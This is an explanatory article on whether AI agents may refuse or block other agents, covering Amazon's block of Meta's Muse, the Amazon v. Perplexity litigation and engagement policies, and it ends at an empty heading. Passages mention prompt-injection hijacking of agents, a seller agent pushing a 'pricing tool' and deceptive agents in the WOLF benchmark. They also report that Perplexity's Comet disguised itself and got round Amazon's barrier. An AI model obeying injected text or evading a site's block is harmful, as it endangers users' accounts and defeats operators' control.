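# Whether AI agents should be able to block or refuse other agents

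## What it means for one AI agent to refuse another

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions for someone, such as browsing websites, buying goods or sending messages. Most current agents are built around a large language model. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, these systems are agents because they work in a loop. They plan a step, act with the tools they have, observe the outcome and plan again. An agent can therefore try another approach when it meets an obstacle, such as a website that will not load.

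An agent usually has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does, and a party it acts for. Sometimes these are the same, as when an insurer runs an agent that sorts its own claims. Often they differ, as when a shopper sends Muse, a personal assistant run by Meta that can shop and look things up, on an errand. A user's agent is one that a person sends to act for them on services that others run. Services have operators too, so when Muse visits an online shop, the parties involved are Meta, the shop's operator and the shopper. For each side, the counterparty is the agent or service on the other side.

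Reid and colleagues consulted firms in several industries and found that by mid-2026 few had deliberately connected their agents to one another, though consumers' agents were starting to turn up as "users" of services meant for customers. Some operators turn them away. A refusal is any decision not to interact with a counterparty, whoever makes it and however they carry it out. This excludes a model declining a harmful request from its own user, because there is no counterparty, and it excludes accidents. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes how Walmart agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but the site's human-verification checks stopped the agent anyway. This was not a refusal, because nobody at Walmart had decided to block the agent, though the shopper could not tell the difference.

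### Four levels of refusal

An agent can decline in the middle of a conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents for different people or firms had to work together or bargain, each with documents and instructions that the others could not see. Some runs were contract negotiations between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. If the buyer's agent broke off the negotiation because it doubted the seller's figures, that would be a refusal. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a proposal for layered rules between agents, suggests that an agent might respond to a message that breaks the norms of an exchange by disregarding it, withdrawing from the conversation, pursuing its goal by other means, or reporting the message to an institution. It also proposes "personal firewalls",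 filters that catch some messages before the agent processes them. One might screen out threats if the model tends to give in to them.

A block is a refusal that an operator sets in advance and that software applies automatically to a named agent or a class of agents. Williams Sonoma, the American kitchenware retailer, has banned outside AI shoppers from its website. According to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026), the company's own assistant, Olive, looks likely to be the only agent it allows there. Operators can also write such rules for the agents they send out. Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm specify which counterparties its agents may engage with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when they must withdraw.

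An operator's decision has wider effects when the operator runs a marketplace. Exclusion is the removal of an agent from a whole platform or network, so that nobody there can deal with it. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) reports that eBay began blocking some third-party agents, including Muse, in November 2026. One user lost a daily digest of watches for sale that Muse had provided for several weeks. The individual sellers of those watches had no say in the decision and might have wanted the business. eBay denies imposing a blanket ban, and access was inconsistent on 12 November, so this was at most a partial exclusion.

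The widest level is a shared blocklist, a list of refused parties that many operators apply together. The closest equivalent for agents comes from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Engadget reports that since 15 September 2026, new domains on Cloudflare by default admit search engines' crawlers but block AI training bots and agents on pages that carry advertisements. Owners can change this setting. Unlike a true shared blocklist, it covers a class of visitor, and the owners did not agree on it together. The effect is similar, though, because many sites turn away the same visitors even if their owners never considered the setting.

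The levels differ in how much the decider knows. An agent in a conversation has at least processed what the other agent wrote. A default that covers thousands of sites takes effect before the visiting agent has sent a message, and whoever set it knows nothing about the agent's task or the person it is acting for. Decisions at the levels where the decider knows less also affect more people.

### How operators signal a refusal

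Operators and agents use a few standard devices to tell each other who they are and what they allow.

- A user agent string is a line of text that a browser or other program sends to a website to identify itself. (The name is older than AI agents; "user agent" is web jargon for a browser.)
- Robots.txt is a file in which a site's owner lists the parts that automated crawlers should leave alone.
- A terms-of-use clause is a contractual condition on using a service. eBay's user agreement, for instance, prohibits "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review.
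- An Agent Card is the self-description that an agent publishes under the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for messages between agents. The specification from Google has it state the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, address and authentication requirements.

Robots.txt files and user agent strings do not by themselves keep an agent out. RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the published standard for robots.txt, says crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A user agent string helps a shop only if the visitor sends an honest one. The shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser did not, and National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* notes that an identifying string would have allowed Amazon to block it. To stop an agent, the site's server has to recognise it and decline to respond. Cryptographic signatures that prove identity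 would make agents easier to recognise, where agents use them.

### Freedom to refuse and enforceable refusal

Suppose an online shop selling kitchen knives decides not to serve shopping agents. It configures its server to reject any visitor whose user agent string names one, and it adds a clause to its terms saying so. Very little prevents this in the United States. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write, with regret, that existing law, terms of service and practice leave platforms "practically unlimited discretion to block agent access". The shop is free to refuse, meaning that it has no duty to deal with the agent.

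Suppose a customer installs an agent that works inside her own browser, logs in to the shop's site with her own password, and tells the agent to buy a paring knife. The agent identifies itself with the same string as an ordinary browser, so the server lets it through and the order arrives. The shop finds out and wants to sue the company that makes the agent. The obvious law to use is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, which had very similar facts, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that the agent's maker probably had not accessed the site's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court treated the agent as a tool that the customer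 used to enter the site.

The shop was free to block the agent and did, but when the agent got in anyway, the shop had no remedy under that statute against the agent's maker. The shop lacks an enforceable refusal, one that others have a legal duty to respect.

Courts have not settled how far the gap extends. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and left claims in contract and tort open. It also depended on the agent's design, in which the customer's own computer handled all communication with the shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's reading of the decision, warns that a company whose servers contact the website directly could still be liable. Our shop could also try to enforce its terms against the customer, though that would be an awkward way to treat a buyer. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity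 Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge cut parts of Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed.

Refusals have been enforceable before. Pattison and colleagues cite a case from 2000 in which eBay objected to Bidder's Edge, a site that gathered auction listings with a crawler responsible for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The court ordered the crawler to stop, on the theory that it trespassed on eBay's equipment. Three years later California's highest court narrowed that theory when it rejected Intel's similar claim against a former employee whose mass emails had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. To win this kind of claim, an operator that refused a visitor must therefore also show that the visitor did harm or was likely to.

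An operator under a duty to deal must serve the agent, so it has neither the freedom to refuse nor a refusal that a court would enforce. American websites have no general duty of this kind towards agents. Pattison and colleagues come nearest to proposing one. Under their principle of delegation, anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that acts for them and can prove it, with "a strong presumption against that access being blocked". They would still let a platform restrict agents to address concrete harms, provided it chose the least restrictive means.

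### Where agents meet

How much this matters depends on what other governance the two sides share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

In the simplest case, one organisation runs every agent. A company might have one agent that classifies requests to its IT help desk and another that resets passwords. Refusal is hardly an issue there, because if the company does not want the two to interact, it can cut the link or change their permissions without asking anyone.

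In a federated setting, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. No organisation can correct another's agent directly, but the shared framework gives them a way to raise disputes about who should deal with whom. A mediating party may also vouch for the members.

The open internet has no such framework. An agent there may be unable to tell whom another party represents, or even whether that party is an AI. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that such agents do not form a society, however often they interact, because they have no shared protocol or norms and no way to resolve disputes.

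Refusal matters most in this third setting because the operator has few other options. It cannot correct a stranger's agent or shut it down, and there is no rulebook under which to complain. It can decide whether to engage, how much to risk, and when to leave. Waiting to see how the stranger behaves is also unsafe, because evidence builds up only over repeated dealings and, as Reid and colleagues point out, an adversary can manipulate it. They cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although competent human players find the game roughly balanced. Because the game is built around hidden liars, it exaggerates how often agents will meet them, but the result suggests that agents are poor at spotting them.

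Another reason comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, who found no case in their runs of an agent going back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. If agents take what they are told on trust, the earlier decision about whom to listen to matters a great deal, at least until the protocols that carry their messages check the claims.

Reid and colleagues treat entry into the open setting as a choice that an organisation makes when it deploys its agents. That fits a firm that sends agents out, but it fits a shop with a public website less well, because customers' agents can arrive at the checkout even if the shop has deployed no agents itself.

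### What a refusal costs, and who should decide

How much each side loses from a refusal depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets without the interaction. A shopper whose agent cannot enter one kitchenware shop can usually buy the same pan somewhere else. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents. A collector who wants one particular second-hand watch on eBay has a much worse outside option, and so does the seller.

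Refusals also affect people outside the exchange. They may limit contagion, the spread of a harmful instruction or habit from one agent to others. An agent that picks up a poisoned tool from a public directory can pass the damage to every agent that trusts its output, but an operator that refuses its messages may avoid it. Refusals can also cause fragmentation, in which agents lose useful interactions because they cannot reach each other or end up in separate groups. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Walmart plans to admit Muse under a negotiated deal, while United Airlines prohibits third-party agents from booking flights. What an agent can do for its user therefore already depends on which firms its maker has deals with.

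There are four main answers to who should hold the power to refuse. One gives it to the operator that the agent approaches. Another favours the person who sent the agent, so a shop that serves a customer should not ordinarily turn away her agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) frames this as a question about a user's freedom to choose how she exercises the rights attached to her own account. A third gives the power to a body whose shared rules many operators apply, and a rejected agent's operator could appeal to that body. The fourth leaves the decision to the agent itself, case by case, based on what it learns about the other agent.

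## The view that each operator may refuse any agent

Letting each operator refuse any agent is the simplest arrangement and the closest to current American practice. People who hold this view think that whoever runs a service may decide which agents use it and need not justify the decision to the agents' makers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told a conference in November 2026 that each retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with AI agents, according to *亚马逊不排除放行外部 AI 购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Amazon had exercised that right two months earlier.

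### Amazon's block of Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. The agent runs in an ordinary web browser on a cloud computer that Meta sets aside for each user, so it can log in to a shop and buy things for the user. Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's store from the service. Meta declined, as The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports, and on the evening of Sunday 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse. Shoppers could still buy goods there by hand, but those who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up stating that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions.

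Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) lists the three reasons Amazon gave the news site GeekWire for blocking Muse. Amazon said that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse browses without identifying itself, and that Muse seems to collect and keep customers' login credentials, a possible risk to privacy and security. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon also complained to Business Insider that Muse scrapes account data, and that agents bypass the store's personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

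Meta did not reply to reporters' questions about the block, but its launch materials address two of the complaints. It had largely conceded the one about identification by writing that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". On credentials, it said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to Search Engine Journal, a background program on the user's cloud machine holds the real password, and the model handles only a stand-in. When a request leaves the machine, a component called Sentinel swaps the stand-in for the password. If this works as Meta describes, someone who tricks the model into revealing everything it has processed still does not get the password.

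Amazon was right that Muse stores credentials, which Meta had already announced. Amazon also suggested that the storage is unsafe, but it published no evidence for that. As of 22 September, nobody outside Meta had checked the design.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, also said that applications that buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should be open about what they are doing and "respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. She said that food delivery apps and online travel agencies already work this way, because restaurants and airlines opt in. Amazon had used almost the same words in 2025 about Perplexity's Comet browser.

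The comparison with food delivery is imperfect but better than it first looks. Opting in became the norm there partly because of legislation. In 2020, after delivery platforms had listed restaurants that never signed up, California barred them from taking a restaurant's orders without its agreement. A delivery app stands between the diner and the restaurant, whereas a Muse user already has her own Amazon account. But Meta intends to charge businesses fees for transactions that Muse facilitates, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, which would make Muse look much more like a delivery app.

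Amazon's own conduct only partly fits the principle. Its Buy for Me agent shops on other brands' websites and identifies itself. Brands are included by default but can opt out. By that standard, Meta did nothing wrong by sending Muse to Amazon without asking first, but it was wrong to refuse to leave.

Jassy said on Amazon's earnings call of 29 October that few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet, because the experience is "still not great" and no easier than buying from the retailer itself. He answered no when asked, in effect, whether such agents were hurting Amazon's advertising (AdExchanger, *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon’s Income*, 2026). He also said that Amazon expected to work with outside agents eventually. If he is right that few customers shop much this way, the block cost Amazon very little, so it is weak evidence of what operators will do once refusing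 agents means losing a lot of sales.

By late November, Meta and Amazon were discussing a deal. Citing people familiar with the talks, Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that advertising and search results were the two major factors under negotiation.

### Ownership

The argument from ownership can be set out in four steps.

1. Amazon built its store and pays to run it.
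2. Whoever builds and pays for a service may set the conditions on which others use it.
3. Shopping through an outside agent is a different use of the store from shopping by hand.
4. So Amazon may serve a customer and still refuse her agent.

The third step might seem doubtful, since the order that arrives is the same. Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba defended it in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter demanding that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as an ordinary browser. He wrote that Amazon had spent billions of dollars on a shopping experience built around reviews, delivery speed, return rates and each customer's history. An agent may skip all of this. For example, Kaba wrote that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way, which can save a shipment.

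Advertising gives Amazon a stronger reason to refuse agents. Herrera puts its advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, and in theory an agent like Muse would bypass the advertisements. Advertisers help fund the store because people look at it. On this view, a shopper who sends an agent is using the store on terms Amazon never offered, and Jassy is asking to agree on new ones when he demands a "fair exchange of value."

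Critics do better to attack the second step. Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, points out that if he hired a human assistant to buy things for him at Amazon, Amazon would not stop the assistant and apparently could not. Owning a shop has never included control over who shops on a customer's behalf. Amazon's terms also bind the shopper who accepted them, not Meta, so Amazon enforces its complaints about Meta against its own customer.

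Gruber expects Amazon to reply that it will not let Meta's software crawl its store and aggregate purchasing data, and he suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents out of Instagram and Facebook. Meta had more than 10 million people set up with Muse by October, so its software can learn far more about shoppers than a human assistant who works for one household. That difference does not show that the owner's interest outweighs the customer's, and a rule against reusing what the agent sees in the store would deal with the data without turning the customer away.

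The more damaging objection concerns Amazon's motive for blocking Muse, which competes with its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, and Jassy told analysts that American customers who shop with it spend 50% more per order. Keen shoppers may just be more likely to use it, but the figure explains why Amazon wants customers to use it. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) quotes his expectation that it will be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon", which blocking Muse helps to bring about.

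Defenders of the operator can concede that it acts in its own interest. A department store need not let a competitor's staff walk its aisles and advise its customers, whether it keeps them out for the customers' sake or its own. Amazon also says it treats all outside agents alike, and users of the agents Dots, from OpenAI, and Instinct report similar trouble.

American law has long supported this view. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a trader's right to choose whom to deal with, as long as the trader did not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. A kitchenware shop easily meets that condition, but Amazon may not, since the Federal Trade Commission sued it in 2023 for allegedly maintaining an illegal monopoly. Muse's users can still shop elsewhere, as Mint lists Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify among Meta's partners. The ownership argument therefore seems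 sound for most operators but unproven for Amazon, which has pressed it hardest. Amazon's security warnings about Muse are also weaker evidence because it would have a motive to make them whether or not Muse was safe.

### Security

An operator sees the requests that an agent sends, but not the agent's instructions, the model behind it, or who else may have influenced it. Outside influence is the main difficulty, because an attacker can hijack an honest shopper's agent through prompt injection, planting text in a web page or email that the model treats as an instruction, and the hijacked agent still has the right password. Kaba's letter cites a security report on Comet in which one click on a malicious link could make the browser steal data. TechRadar's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says he isn't worried* (2026) mentions a flaw in Muse, found by a security researcher, that let attackers into people's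 connected apps, such as WhatsApp or email.

An operator might refuse agents that are nearly always harmless because the rare harmful one can cause a large loss. Suppose a shop earns $5 on an ordinary order and loses $500 when a hijacked agent abuses a customer's account. Let *p* be the probability that a given agent is hijacked. Admitting the agent is profitable on average only if 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 500*p*, so *p* must be below 5/505, or about 1%. The shop would therefore be right to refuse a class of agents even if 98% of them were not hijacked.

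But the shop's calculation leaves out the shopper. If an honest agent saves her time worth $10, she and the shop together gain $15 from each good order, and admitting the agent is worthwhile up to a risk of 15/515, about 2.9%. If the risk is between the shop's own limit and this one, the shop refuses an agent that it would be better overall to admit. When the shopper bears the loss, the shop may instead admit agents it should refuse, because it has too little reason to be careful. These numbers are invented, but the gap is general, because an operator counts only the harms and benefits that reach it.

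Instead of refusing every unfamiliar agent, an operator can ask agents to identify themselves. The chief information officer of Home Depot, the American hardware chain, said that its online store will accept agents but wants them to do so before they shop. Amazon asked Perplexity for the same thing in a letter. A company whose agent passes for an ordinary customer has little reason to object that the shop did not assess the agent individually.

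However, Muse would not have got in by identifying itself. On 22 September Amazon's robots.txt file disallowed 99 named automated visitors, including GoogleAgent-Shopping, from the entire site. Amazon seems to regard identification as a condition for starting to negotiate. That position is defensible, but security alone does not justify it. Risk justifies refusing an agent until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. An operator that would still refuse after that is relying on ownership, and should have to defend the refusal on those grounds.

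### Liability

When an agent orders the wrong thing, the customer complains to the shop, which has to process the return, answer the messages and work out whether the customer, the agent or a thief placed the order. Kaba describes Perplexity's 2024 feature "Buy with Pro", which placed orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers risked difficulty returning products because the purchases were not in their own accounts. He adds that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping data secure.

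An operator bears some of the losses when other companies' agents make mistakes, though it did not choose those agents, cannot correct them and has no contract with their makers. If it must also admit them, it has to cover losses from a stranger's product without compensation. On this view, whoever bears a loss should be able to limit it, and refusal is the means available to an operator on the open web.

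Some of the costs Amazon claims cannot be a reason for keeping Comet out, because Amazon incurred them by trying to keep it out. Kaba lists the expense of tracing Comet's activity, building a security measure against it, and doing that work again after Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got round the measure. Those costs may still be recoverable in a lawsuit.

The rest of the cost is real, but the parties can divide it without refusing the agent. The agent's maker could post a deposit, pay for returns above an agreed rate, or accept responsibility for orders the customer did not approve. Payment design can also help. Muse pays with a single-use card number, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, so a thief who later steals the number from a shop cannot use it.

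An operator can answer that a maker has no reason to agree to terms or post a deposit if its agent can enter anyway. This seems right, and it is the best part of the liability argument, but it supports refusal only as a means of getting terms. Once a maker offers to cover the losses, it no longer justifies refusal. The Muse case does not show how well refusal works for this purpose, because Amazon said it was in discussions with Meta at the time of the block, so the block may not have started them.

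### Freedom of association

Some defenders of refusal would say that an operator doesn't have to show that an agent would burden it, because people may choose their company. A choir that had to accept every applicant would not be running itself. A law that forces one party to deal with another needs a justification even if dealing would do no harm.

Philosophers who have examined freedom of association find it narrower than that. Stuart White (1997), in *Freedom of Association and the Right to Exclude*, argues that exclusion rules have an especially strong presumption of legitimacy when the association is essential to its members' conscience, expression or intimate attachments and the rule is necessary to protect the association's main purpose. Kimberley Brownlee (2015), in *Freedom of Association: It's Not What You Think*, defends a still narrower freedom. She argues that we may refuse to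 associate only if nobody needs our contribution, and that people's claims to have their basic social needs met come before anyone's freedom to choose their associates.

An online shop does poorly on White's conditions. Selling paring knives to the public doesn't express a conviction or form a friendship, and the shop already sells to anyone with a payment card. American constitutional law supports the same conclusion. In 1984 the Supreme Court let Minnesota require the Jaycees, a civic organisation for young businessmen, to admit women as full members. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a separate opinion that commercial association has only minimal protection.

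Still, the usual complaint against exclusion is also weaker here. Brownlee is concerned about people whom others leave lonely, and Muse is not lonely. Its user is still welcome at the shop and loses only a convenient way to use it, unless she has a disability that makes the site hard to use by hand. In that case, refusing her agent comes close to refusing her.

The argument does apply to some operators. Suppose a group of bereaved parents runs a private forum, and one member sends an agent to read the posts and summarise them for her each morning. The others may write less freely once they know that software is reading. The forum exists for intimate conversation, which a rule against agents protects, so both of White's conditions hold. But the right belongs to the parents. Neither the forum's software nor the visiting agent has freedom of association in White's or Brownlee's sense, because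 White and Brownlee write about people with consciences, attachments and social needs. Of the four arguments, this one gives the firmest right to refuse, but it gives that right to small groups of people and gives Amazon almost no basis for refusing agents.

### A counterparty engagement policy

Most of these objections are strongest against a blanket refusal. An operator can refuse more selectively by writing the kind of rules that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, suggest for the agents a firm sends out. They call these rules a counterparty engagement policy.

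Imagine a small firm that repairs coffee machines and has an agent to buy spare parts. Its policy might look like this.

| Counterparty | Stakes | Checks beforehand | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers with an account | Up to $2,000 an order | Message carries the signature on file | Bank details change |
| Unknown sellers | $200 an order at first; $500 a month for all of them together | Seller's name and address match the company register | Seller wants payment by another route, or data that the order does not need |
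| Anyone who will not name the business they represent | None | None | Immediately |

The agent needs a pump that costs $80 from the usual supplier. It finds an unknown seller's agent offering the pump at $60, checks the register, and buys one, saving the firm $20. After each order that arrives as promised, the policy raises that seller's limit by the amount saved, so after *n* such orders the limit is 200 + 20*n* dollars.

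This formula guards against a seller that behaves well only until it gets a large order. If the seller takes the money and disappears after *n* good orders, the firm loses at most $200 + $20*n*, but it has already saved $20*n*, so it is at most $200 worse off than if it had stayed with its usual supplier. The monthly ceiling matters too, because otherwise a fraudster with fifty registered companies could collect the first $200 fifty times.

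After ten good orders the seller's limit is $400. The seller now offers thirty pumps for $1,500 if the firm pays in advance. The agent may not accept, however persuasive the offer, and passes it to an employee. If the offer is honest and the employee is too busy to look, the firm misses a saving of $900. This would matter to a growing firm, since it would take ninety good orders for the limit to reach $2,000. Suppose instead that the seller's agent asks the buyer's agent to install a "pricing tool" before it will give a quote. The policy should treat this like a request for unneeded data, so the agent stops, keeps a copy of the message and tells an employee.

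One reason for a firm to set fixed limits, rather than leave these decisions to the model's judgment, is that a fixed limit holds even when the agent accepts a lie. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents never went back to a source to check a peer's claim.

Shops could write the same kind of policy for agents that visit them. For example, a shop could let any agent read product pages, but let only agents that name their maker fill a basket. The customer would confirm the purchase herself, and no agent could change a delivery address or password. Muse could probably comply without much difficulty, since Meta says it already asks users to confirm sensitive actions, as Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* notes. Such a policy would address most of Amazon's stated concerns about security and much of its concern about liability. It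 would not settle the question of advertising, because an agent that buys the right product safely and with its user's approval still does not look at the advertisements.

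## The view that a person's agent may go where the person may

People who side with the shopper think that if a service is open to a person, it should also be open to the agent she sends, on the same terms and within the same limits. Amazon already sells to many shoppers who scroll past its advertisements, and few people would say those shoppers owe it anything. An agent that skips the advertisements does what these shoppers do. Supporters of this view argue from delegation, consumer choice and competition, and these arguments protect different agents.

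### Delegation

When an accountant files a person's tax return or a neighbour collects their parcel, the act counts as the person's own. A shopper with an Amazon account may order a frying pan. If she tells an agent to order it, the pan, address and card are the same, so Amazon needs a reason to treat that order differently.

It is hard to justify refusing a person's agent just because it is software, since her browser is also software that acts for her. Perplexity compared the agent in its Comet browser to the feature that fills in a customer's address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). In a court brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined by Mozilla and others, warned that a site able to veto its visitors' tools could also forbid password managers and screen readers. As a precedent, they pointed to the legal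 threat Facebook sent in 2020 to the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which only changed the experience of visiting Facebook.

Some permissions do not transfer. A gym member or an exam candidate, for example, cannot send a friend instead. Whether a permission transfers depends on whether the service has a reason to deal with that particular person. An exam board does, and so does a dating site, whose other users want to know that they are talking to the person herself. A shop that sells pans has little reason to care who is buying, since it mostly needs a payment and an address.

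Scarce goods are a harder case. A fan may buy a concert ticket, but software that tries a thousand times a second will beat every fan who clicks by hand. The United States outlawed some of this in 2016 with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which prohibits bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. Such a law is compatible with the delegation argument, under which an agent has only the rights its user already has. If a fan is limited to four tickets and one place in the queue, the same limits apply when her agent buys for her.

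The argument also assumes that the agent really works for her. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish intermediaries that represent one party, as a lawyer should, from those that go between two, as a matchmaker does. They want "agent advocates", which serve only the user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, rather than "platform agents", which a company such as Meta or Amazon controls and designs to serve its own interests. They concede that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a firm that starts with a loyal agent may later change direction.

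A disloyal agent is mainly the shopper's problem, though. If an agent steers her towards a worse pan because somebody paid for the placement, it has wronged her, but it is not the shop's place to protect her. The shop has better grounds for complaint when nobody is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues would address this with credentials that trace an agent's actions to a responsible person or company and could also certify its duty of loyalty to the user.

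### Consumer choice

An agent can check more shops than a person has the patience to. Suppose nineteen shops sell the same pan, and each shop's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $60. A shopper who checks *n* shops will find a lowest price of 40 + 20/(*n* + 1) dollars on average. If checking a shop by hand takes $1.50 worth of her time, she should stop after three, because a fourth would lower the expected price by only $1. She then pays $45 on average, while an agent that checks all nineteen at almost no cost gets her the pan for an average of $41.

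If one shop blocks the agent, the expected price rises by five cents. If ten of the nineteen block it, the price rises to $42, and she is still better off than when she shopped by hand. So the argument from consumer choice is weak against a block by one ordinary shop among many. It is strong when the blocking shop is the only seller, is often much cheaper than the others, or is so large that a comparison without it is worth little.

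Amazon argues that agents make shopping worse because they ignore its reviews and recommendations. That may be true, but a customer whose agent buys her a bad pan can stop using the agent. Perplexity responded to Amazon's lawsuit by saying, "Easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Civil society groups also worry about who gets to check on large platforms. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief describing how journalists and researchers use automated tools, often because no other method works at a platform's scale. In one project, volunteers used a special browser to share what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites ProPublica reporters who used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best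 deals from many people. These were research tools, not shopping agents, but a shop allowed to choose which software can read its prices can also keep out people who audit those prices.

### When the operator has its own agent

Amazon, which blocked Meta's Muse, offers its own shopping assistant. The general worry is lock-in. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent gets better as it learns about its user, so leaving it after some years would be harder than leaving a website. If each large shop admitted only its own agent, a shopper would need a different agent for each one, and the shops would have little reason to let their agents mention that a product is cheaper elsewhere.

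Firms have long fought comparison tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites Southwest Airlines' suit against Farechase, which a court ruled on in 2004, and Ryanair's against Booking.com, both of which used the federal anti-hacking statute. Perplexity made the same accusation against Amazon on appeal, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

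Kapoor and colleagues propose that competition regulators forbid digital platforms to block AI agents from their ordinary user interfaces. Regulators might also require platforms to offer properly authorised agents a direct data connection. The researchers compare this to net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike.

Their argument fits Muse badly. Meta runs Muse and plans to charge businesses for the sales it brings them, which makes Muse a platform agent by their definition. If Amazon were forced to let Muse in, one powerful intermediary might replace another. They also list obstruction by shops and news sites as one reason platform agents might prove less dangerous than they fear. The competition argument is therefore strongest when a dominant shop shuts out an agent whose maker has no platform of its own. It hardly applies to Williams Sonoma,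 which prefers its own assistant, Olive, but sells only a small share of all cookware.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts took up the delegation argument in a lawsuit about Comet. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity got round it within a day. Amazon then complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September, and sued in November.

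Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and on a similar Californian law. It asked at the same time for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while the case continues. To win on the federal statute, as Cooley sets out, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation or beyond what it had,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer, a term that covers nearly any machine on the internet,
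5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She wrote that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. If that distinction holds, delegation is no defence, because the customer cannot pass on permission that the shop has withdrawn.

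She took the distinction from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a site that showed people their friends' updates from several social networks on one page. With users' consent, it also used their Facebook data to send promotional messages, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that Facebook could revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly given it their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

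The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity had asked that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses, but PPC Land reports that the judge refused. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, so Comet could still be used to shop on Amazon.

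Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one of the appeal judges worried aloud about "unintended consequences" at the hearing on 11 June. On 4 August the court threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which rested almost entirely on the first item in the list above.

### What the appeals court decided

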